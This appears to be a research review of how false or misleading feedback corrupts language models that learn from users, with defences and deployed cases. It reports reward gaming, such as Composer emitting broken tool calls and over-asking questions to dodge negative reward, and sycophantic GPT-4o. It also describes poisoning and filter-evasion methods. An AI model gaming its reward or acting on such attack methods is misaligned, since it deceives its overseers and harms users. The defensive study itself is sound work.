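Three settings determine how quickly new feedback displaces old behaviour. The recency of the training data works like a sliding window, because a provider that trains only on last month's ratings gives older ones no weight. The share of replayed data sets how much of each update repeats old examples. The penalty strength β sets how far the policy may move from the reference model. With the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy satisfies

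policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

for every answer y. A small β lets the scores override the reference model, and a large β keeps the policy close to it.

None of these settings discounts the past as predictably as the forgetting factor λ, because fine-tuning changes old behaviour unevenly, depending on which weights the new examples alter. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained a model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 unrelated school maths problems. Afterwards it gave unsafe answers to 66 percent of harmful test requests.

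Replayed examples keep their full weight as long as they stay in the store. A reference penalty pulls the policy towards one fixed earlier state, much as exponential resetting returns an estimator's information to a chosen level.

### How flipped preferences change the outcome

Suppose the better of two answers wins 55 percent of honest comparisons. If a fault flips 20 percent of all labels at random, the better answer wins 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 45 = 53 percent. The reward model still scores the better answer higher, but the margin over 50 percent shrinks from 5 points to 3, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons. If instead 20 percent of raters always choose the worse answer, the better one wins only 0.8 × 55 = 44 percent, and the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher.

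Random flips cannot reverse a preference unless they affect more than half of the labels. Hostile raters can reverse a close preference more easily than a clear one. If an answer wins 55 percent of honest comparisons, the preference reverses when just over 9 percent of raters are hostile. If it wins 90 percent, reversal takes more than 44 percent.

The reference penalty then determines how strongly the policy acts on the learned preference. The table shows how often the policy produces the better of two answers if the reference model produces each equally often.

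| Feedback | Comparisons won by the better answer | Policy with β = 1 | Policy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 53% | 53% | 77% |
| 20% of raters always choose the worse answer | 44% | 44% | 8% |

A weak penalty turns a small advantage into a large one, whether the advantage is real or false. A strong penalty limits the damage, but the model then hardly learns from honest raters either.

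### Random errors and errors that a model can exploit

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a program, replaces the human rater. This makes controlled experiments easier because the experimenters know the correct reward before they corrupt it. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. At each step, the model wrote a group of programs for the same problem, and training favoured those that passed more tests than the group average. In the main experiment, the researchers inverted all of a group's test results with probability p. They then scored the trained models with correct tests on 90 other problems.

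Without corruption, the average score was 0.890 out of 1. It stayed within 1 point (0.01) of this score at noise rates up to 20 percent, fell by 2 points at 30 percent and dropped substantially at 40 percent. The estimates are uncertain, and at 20 percent noise the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting the feedback for a whole group exactly reverses its update. If each group is inverted with probability p and there is no clipping, the average update is therefore 1 − 2p times the clean one, or 60 percent of it at p = 0.2. It has the same direction as the clean update as long as p is below one half.

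At a 10 percent noise rate, the final score was lower when each program's results flipped independently (0.863, from only two runs) than when whole groups flipped together (0.883). One likely reason is that training rescales the differences within each group. If all eight programs in a group fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Inverting all eight rewards doesn't change that. But if an error makes a single program appear to pass, its reward is 2.6 standard deviations above the group average, and the model learns from it as if it were a rare success. Independent flips at 10 percent produce at least one false reward in 57 percent of such groups.

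*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a single number, J, to separate slow learning from reversed learning. J is the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Errors mainly affect the speed of learning if J is above zero, but accuracy falls as training continues if J is below zero. A checker that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.6, the same as an otherwise perfect checker whose verdicts are randomly flipped 20 percent of the time.

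An average like this can hide errors that a model can exploit. If the same checker accepts one kind of wrong answer 95 percent of the time, J is −0.05 for that kind, and training can make such answers more common than correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a reference penalty. False rewards that a model can learn to trigger may halt progress or cause a collapse, sometimes even if they are rare at first.

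*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is less optimistic about noise. It distinguishes faulty checkers from wrong reference answers, which may explain part of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so errors on the same problem partly cancelled out, whereas a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time.

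### Ratings from hostile users

Hillel and colleagues tested what an attacker could achieve as an ordinary user, able only to write prompts and rate the answers the model wrote. The attacker used prompts that sometimes led the model to make a false claim, and approved the answers that made it. The experimenters mixed 200 of these poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and used KTO to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters.

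On a multiple-choice test about an invented animal, the model then chose the false claim in up to 65 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 percent. On open-ended questions, the model wrote insecure code in 60 percent of its solutions but rarely stated invented facts. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16 percent of open-ended answers contained the false content. The figures under DPO were much lower, at 11 percent for the multiple-choice test and 5 percent for open-ended answers, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

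The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial claim in 73 percent of trials. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't correct the false claim because most of it is about other things. Similarly, clean data can't correct an estimator's error in a direction where the inputs carry no information. The ceiling of ν/(1−ν) from the worst-case theorems doesn't apply here, because it requires clean data to correct the same quantity that the attacker is changing.

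Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* that an attacker can also mislead an online learner into adopting an inferior policy of the attacker's choice with little manipulation of the feedback. They support the proof with simulations.

### Scrambled and false training answers

Fine-tuning data can also contain wrong example answers. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 11,000 questions and answers, with 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the answers corrupted.

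Reversing the order of the letters lowered accuracy the most. At 25 percent contamination, average accuracy was close to zero, even though the experimenters undid the reversal before scoring the output. The models adopted the reversed format almost every time, although three quarters of their training answers were normal. With reversed word order, accuracy was about 45 percent at the same contamination level. With answers taken from other questions, accuracy fell more gradually, from about 80 percent to zero as contamination increased.

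When the false answers were fluent and on topic, the models followed the false pattern about 70 percent of the time, and larger models learned it more readily. The lowest contamination level tested was 25 percent, so the results give little indication of how a few bad examples would affect a model.

### Screening feedback

A provider can intervene at several points between collecting feedback and releasing a model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and defences used before, during and after fine-tuning. Defences from one phase rarely worked against attacks from another, so a provider needs more than one defence.

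Screening removes suspicious feedback before training. The results of Scaria and colleagues suggest that a simple check of language or topic would catch reversed text but miss fluent false answers. Models that had learned to give such answers still wrote almost perfectly grammatical text that closely resembled the correct answers in subject and wording. Screens for harmful content also have gaps. Alssum and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Halawi and colleagues that encodes harmful examples to get them past moderation filters.

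A screen can also discard ratings that contradict the current reward model, but this slows adaptation to legitimate changes in preference. Suppose users change their minds, and an answer that used to win 30 percent of comparisons now wins 70 percent. If the screen drops 60 percent of the ratings that contradict the old preference, only 28 of every 70 votes for the new favourite remain, against 30 for the old one. The new favourite then wins 48 percent of the remaining comparisons, and the reward model keeps the old preference. An attacker can pass the same screen by submitting false ratings that differ only slightly from what the reward model expects and shifting them gradually.

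### Limiting each source's share

A cap on ratings per account limits the influence of an attacker who rates heavily from one account. If one account supplies the hostile 20 percent of ratings in the preference example, capping it at 1 percent of all ratings raises the better answer's win rate from 44 to 54 percent. But an attacker with twenty accounts can stay within the cap and restore the original effect. The cap therefore only helps if accounts are hard to obtain or the provider can detect that they are acting together.

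Hillel and colleagues didn't test such caps, but their results suggest that capping each source's share of all ratings would be too weak, because their 100 poisoned examples made up less than 1 percent of the data. A provider would have to limit the number of ratings from each source on each subject. A tight limit would also delay corrections from legitimate users, such as specialists or speakers of a less common language, who may be the only people who rate certain answers.

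### Robust losses

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that a single flipped label has bounded influence in a simple version of DPO, even without gradient clipping. In this version, each answer has a fixed feature vector, and the policy's preference between two answers depends linearly on the difference v between their vectors. Flipping a label changes that comparison's gradient by βv, whatever the current parameters are. Each feature vector has a length of at most 1, so the change has a length of at most 2β. An attacker therefore has to flip many labels and choose them well.

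The Trim-K defence removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect before training, without trying to identify the false ones. If an attacker flips at most K of N labels, the remaining flips can change the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N−K), where δ is the largest effect left in the data. Removing comparisons also introduces error, which the full guarantee includes.

Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on 160,000 comparisons with 30 percent of the labels flipped. They measured how far the resulting policy diverged from one trained on clean data. When the flips targeted the comparisons with the largest effect, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack aimed for a particular policy, combining Trim-K with a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

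An attacker can avoid much of the defence by flipping comparisons that Trim-K keeps. Trim-K also needs an upper limit on the number of flips, and with a limit of 30 percent it discards nearly a third of the data, including genuine comparisons between very different answers. In further tests with smaller attacks, the error the defences introduced could outweigh the harm they prevented.

Another approach is to correct for an estimated error rate. If labels flip at random with a known probability p, the formula (w − p)/(1 − 2p) recovers the honest win rate from the observed rate w. At p = 0.2, it corrects 53 percent to 55 percent. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) builds corrections for false positives and false negatives into the policy update and reports clear advantages. But the formula assumes random errors, so it makes the estimate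 worse when hostile raters coordinate an attack, moving the observed rate of 44 percent down to 40 percent.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison, using a classifier trained on features of the text, so it can handle errors that depend on the subject. However, the classifier may mistake a new preference for an error because it has learned what errors usually look like, and an attacker can choose comparisons where disagreement looks normal.

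*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) weights each comparison in online RLHF according to the learner's uncertainty. In the usual form of this method, a comparison counts for less when the learner is uncertain, whereas covariance inflation gives it more weight. Without constants and minor terms, the paper's regret bound is √(K/α) + C/α, where K is now the number of episodes, C is the number of flipped labels, and α is the share of worst outcomes in which the learner aims to do well. Focusing on a smaller share makes the guarantee more sensitive to corruption. With 10,000 episodes and 100 flips, both terms are 100 at α = 1, but at α = 0.1 the first is 316 and the second is 1,000.

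### Replay and reference penalties

Alssum and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of replay and reference penalties. They first trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples. Of these, 90 percent were school maths problems from GSM8K and 10 percent were harmful requests with harmful answers, so the corrupted feedback consisted of example answers rather than ratings. Attack success is the share of harmful test requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over three test sets.

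Dark experience replay (DER) stores requests x from the safety training, along with the safe model's raw output scores z for them. While the model f learns the new data, DER also replays the stored requests and adds the penalty

c‖f(x) − z‖²,

where c sets the strength. The model therefore has to keep reproducing its earlier output on these requests. DER used 250 stored examples, or 5 percent of the size of the new dataset.

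Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps a frozen copy of the safe model and stores no old examples. It adds the penalty c‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖² to training, where h(x) and h_safe(x) are the current model's and the frozen copy's internal representations of a new example x. Training on another model's outputs like this is called distillation.

| Method | Attack success, 10% harmful data | 20% harmful | 30% harmful | Maths accuracy, 10% harmful | Refusals of harmless requests, 10% harmful |
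|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| DER | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

Both methods prevented nearly all unsafe answers at 10 percent, but maths accuracy was 1.6 to 2.0 points lower. The accuracy test had 500 problems, so differences this small may be due to chance. DER had a clearer drawback, because the model refused 14.4 percent of requests that only looked harmful.

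LwF failed once 20 percent of the data was harmful. Its penalty applies only to the new examples, which include the harmful ones, while DER keeps training on trusted requests. The LwF result with 10 percent harmful data also needs confirmation, because its attack success in the main results is identical to the decimal with and without harmful data on all three tasks that Alssum and colleagues tested. That would be a surprising coincidence for separate training runs.

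DER kept attack success to 3.5 percent with a store of only 50 examples. SafeInstr, an earlier method that simply mixes safety examples into the training data, kept it to 5.8 percent, so most of the benefit may come from replay itself. Penalising changes to important weights worked much less well. Elastic weight consolidation, which takes this approach, left attack success at 44.8 percent on the maths task even without harmful data.

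Replay protects only behaviour that the store represents, so an attacker could still teach the model something unrelated to the stored requests, such as a false fact. An attacker could also corrupt the store itself. If the provider decides that the model should answer some requests it used to refuse, the provider has to update the stored outputs, or replay will keep training the refusals back in.

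A reference penalty protects more broadly, but KTO and DPO both include one and Hillel and colleagues' attack still succeeded. The penalty's long-run effect also depends on whether the reference changes. Suppose the hostile 20 percent of raters from the example stay active and β is 1. With a fixed reference, the better answer's share stays at 44 percent however many rounds follow. If the provider makes each updated model the next reference, the share falls to about 8 percent after ten rounds. Slowly changing teachers in test-time adaptation accumulate errors in the same way. A fixed reference avoids this accumulation, but it also keeps pulling the model away from genuine changes, even ones that have lasted for many rounds.

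### Tests on trusted data before release

A provider can also test each updated model on examples whose correct answers it trusts. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used such tests while training Qwen3 8B to write short stories, which a second copy of the same model graded. Every 50 steps, a much stronger language model, standing in for a human expert, graded 100 new stories. If its scores had fallen significantly, the researchers stopped training and used fresh expert feedback to improve the grader.

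These tests were necessary because the policy learned to exploit the grader. The expert's scores rose, then began to fall within a few hundred steps. Training on the uncorrected grader achieved 8 percent of the improvement that direct training on expert scores produced. With the tests and improved grading instructions, that figure rose to as much as 35 percent. This took about 3,000 expert grades, roughly a fiftieth of what direct training needed. The experiment shows that small trusted tests can detect exploitable errors, but because nobody poisoned the feedback, it doesn't show that they can stop an attacker.

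The choice of test strongly affects whether the damage is detected. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, a test of maths accuracy alone would have ranked plain fine-tuning above both defences. Hillel and colleagues' model kept nearly the same score on a general knowledge test after the attack. Random prompts can also miss rare failures. If a false behaviour affects 1 percent of prompts, a test of 100 random prompts misses it 37 percent of the time. If it affects one prompt in 10,000, the same test misses it 99 percent of the time. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by targeting a narrow subject or a behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger.

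Trusted tests can also block legitimate changes, because they reflect what the provider considered correct when it wrote them. A model that has learned a new fact or user preference may fail an outdated test. New expert judgements avoid this problem but cost more. Ye and Benton used most of their expert grades for the trusted tests and for choosing between graders.

### Rollback

If a test fails, or a problem appears after release, the provider can restore an earlier version of the model. Ye and Benton found that the effects of a model exploiting its grader were difficult to reverse, which favours restoring an earlier version over training further with better feedback. In a comparison run without improved grading, they kept the last version before the expert's scores began to fall. They did not test rollback after deliberate poisoning.

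Restoring old weights removes everything the model has learned since they were saved, true or false. If an attack began at the third update and the provider notices it at the tenth, going back to the second update also discards what the model learned from the genuine feedback in those eight rounds. The provider can train on the feedback from those rounds again, but only after removing the poisoned part, because otherwise the model will learn the same error again.

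Slow attacks are especially hard to undo. If the provider keeps only the last five versions and the attack started eight updates ago, every saved version contains some of the corruption. An attacker can also misuse the safeguard by causing conspicuous failures that each trigger a rollback, so the model may never keep what honest users have taught it.

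## Evidence from deployed systems that learn from users

In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of a ChatGPT model after user ratings apparently helped make it flatter people. OpenAI reported no attack. Products that learn from users can go wrong because people deliberately submit false feedback, because honest feedback measures the wrong thing, or because the operator gives a signal the wrong weight. Operators have reported examples of all three.

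### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Early usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The first users to receive the update had it for up to five days.

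OpenAI trains such updates in batches. It had released five major ones for GPT-4o in about a year. Each involves fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

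A simple example shows how honest ratings can do this. Suppose training rewards each answer with

(1−w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight of the user ratings. A candid answer scores 1 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher reward as soon as w exceeds 0.44. With a reference penalty of β = 0.1, and a reference model that produces both answers equally often, raising w from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the share of candid answers from 90 to 38 percent. No rating in this example is false, so outlier filters and limits on each user's share of the ratings would not help.

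In the GPT‑4o case, the feedback measured the wrong thing and the reward was badly weighted. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer at the time, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction should be a better measure of the value of advice, but that feedback arrives later, so the model would be slower to follow real changes in what users want.

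It is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post describes a version trained without the ratings.

Testing before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests are partly based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test wasn't independent of the training signal, and a model that had learned to earn approval would tend to pass it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting concerns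 about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

### A reward whose effect outlived it

A later fault at OpenAI came from a reward for style. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward for good answers accidentally favoured creature metaphors. This personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. The rest came from other modes, because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to them.

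According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had that personality.

The fault was harmless, and user ratings played no reported part in it, but it is relevant here because the effect returned after the operator had removed its source. Correcting a reward stops new errors, but it doesn't correct training data that earlier models have already influenced. Similarly, a false example in a replay store can still be used for training after the source of the error is fixed.

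### Live training at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models far more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

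In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1−p) on average, which is positive when p is above 25 percent. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

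False acceptances distort this reward more than false rejections do. If 20 percent of the responses come from accounts that reject everything, honest users must accept a suggestion 31 percent of the time before showing it earns a positive average reward. If the same accounts accept everything, the threshold is 6 percent, and the model learns to show many suggestions that almost no honest user wants. The post reports no such attack.

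Ordinary behaviour can also produce false labels. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* presents an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A user who spends longer than that reading a good suggestion therefore trains the model not to make it. The imitation is a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often this happens at Cursor.

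Cursor published an account of a second live system on 26 March 2026. In it, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how the company trains Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights.
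3. It runs automatic tests to check for significant regressions.
4. It releases the new version if the results are good.

During training, Composer learned two ways to exploit the reward. The first involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these never received a negative reward. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20 percent of the time. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely and broken calls more likely, even though broken calls are never directly rewarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

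The same risk applies to any screening rule that drops feedback. Dropping random outliers is fairly safe because they come from outside the learner. But if the learner's output determines which feedback the operator drops, training can increase the behaviour whose feedback is dropped.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Both exploits arose from faults in the reward and could occur even when users were honest.

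Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes exploitation more likely but also harder to sustain, because real users notice when a model fails to do its job. This is plausible for broken tool calls but less so for flattery, because the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it. Exploitation isn't specific to live feedback, since unexpected exploits also appeared when Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of artificial tasks.

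Cursor compared versions of Composer in an A/B test. With live training, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. This is evidence that such training can improve a product on balance. Cursor's post gives no margins of error for these figures, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of false or misleading feedback from that of other feedback.

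### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Deliberate corruption of feedback is best documented for spam filters, where attackers have a financial motive. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

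Bursztein describes attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter with false reports, but doesn't say how many false reports there were, what share of all reports they made up, or how much more spam got through. Laboratory results can't supply these figures. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, another spam filter, useless. But Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so the same share might have a very different effect there.

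To protect filters of this kind, Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data a few users or internet addresses can supply, comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a trusted set of examples. This implies training in batches, since a filter that changed after every report would leave no time for the last two steps. The post doesn't give Gmail's update interval.

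A spam filter can limit each user's influence by giving less weight to later reports from the same user. If a user's first report counts fully and each later one counts half as much as the one before, a thousand reports from one account count for less than two full reports. First reports from many different people still count in full, so the filter can respond quickly to a new kind of spam. As with any cap per account, an attacker can get round this by using many accounts, and Bursztein notes that such limits have encouraged a black market in accounts and internet addresses.

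A large difference between the new classifier and the old one may come from false reports or from a new spam campaign, so comparing the two is not enough to identify the cause (the attribution problem).

### Tay

The published evidence falls short of showing that Microsoft's chatbot Tay was poisoned, although Tay is often cited as an example. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 and apologised two days later. Microsoft had promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company suspended the account within 16 hours, after Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets. That is at least 100 a minute, too many for people to check before they appeared.

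IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Microsoft as saying that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. PCWorld pointed out that Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked. Many outsiders believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it learned the phrases it repeated.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot within hours, but it provides little evidence about how an online learner responds to false feedback. Repeating a phrase on command requires no learning, so to establish poisoning, Microsoft would have had to show that the attackers' messages changed what Tay later wrote to other people. It published no such data, and it didn't say whether conversations changed the model's weights, a store of phrases or neither.

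### Update speed and the time to notice a fault

The systems differ greatly in how much time they leave for testing.

| System | Time between updates | Checks before release | Operator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About ten weeks | Evaluations, expert testers, A/B test | Restored the previous version |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | None described | No fault reported |
| Composer | About five hours | Automatic tests | Changed the reward |
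| Gmail's filter | Not published | Old and new classifier compared, trusted examples (recommended) | Not published |
| Tay | Not published | Not described in detail | Took the account offline |

Even the fastest of these systems updates in batches, although Cursor calls its training of Tab online. Large batches dilute the effect of a single false rating. Cursor also trains Composer almost entirely on responses to the current version, so old ratings aren't replayed, though their effect on the weights can persist.

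Frequent updates leave less time to notice a subtle fault. OpenAI needed about two days of public use to recognise the sycophancy. In two days, Composer can go through nine update cycles, training each new version on interactions with the previous one. If the automatic tests don't measure the fault, all nine versions can pass. Frequent updates also let a corrected reward take effect within hours, unless earlier updates have done damage that further training fails to reverse.

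In January 2026, most large language models still learned from feedback in large batches. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* noted that month that praising a model during a chat doesn't change its weights. Pressure to use more live data is growing. The June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data.

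Reports suggest that xAI is moving toward learning from users with Grok 4.20. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which the company collects user feedback, trains on it and runs A/B tests before each release. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, says that Elon Musk confirmed weekly upgrades in March. Both sources are weak, and xAI doesn't appear to have published a technical account, so it is unclear how much of each upgrade comes from user feedback.

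Other companies sell similar methods as a service. Datawizz (2026) announced a product that turns users' corrections of a model's answers into preference data and treats reopened customer complaints as negative outcomes. In its press release, the company lists noisy signals and overfitting to recent traffic as known failure modes and says that data-quality checks and staged releases address them, but it gives no error rates with or without these checks.

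### Missing measurements

None of these operators reports a poisoning rate (the share of feedback that was deliberately false) or measures how much a known amount of false feedback changed a deployed model. The cases show that misleading feedback and badly designed rewards reach products and that attackers try to corrupt training data, but not how often deliberate corruption succeeds. Companies can only describe the failures they notice, and they choose which of those to publish, so a slow attack on a narrow subject might never become public.

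The effect of forgetting is hard to isolate in these accounts because none of them compares two learners that received the same corrupted feedback but forgot old data at different rates. OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once. Cursor's A/B test had a control group, but it measured the benefit of further training as a whole.

An operator could make that comparison without exposing users to the test models. The operator would add a known number of false ratings on one subject to an archive of real feedback, then train copies of the model that differ only in how much old data they replay. Testing the copies on questions about that subject with trusted answers would measure the damage. Training them on feedback from a period when users' preferences really changed would show how much more slowly the better-protected copies adapt.
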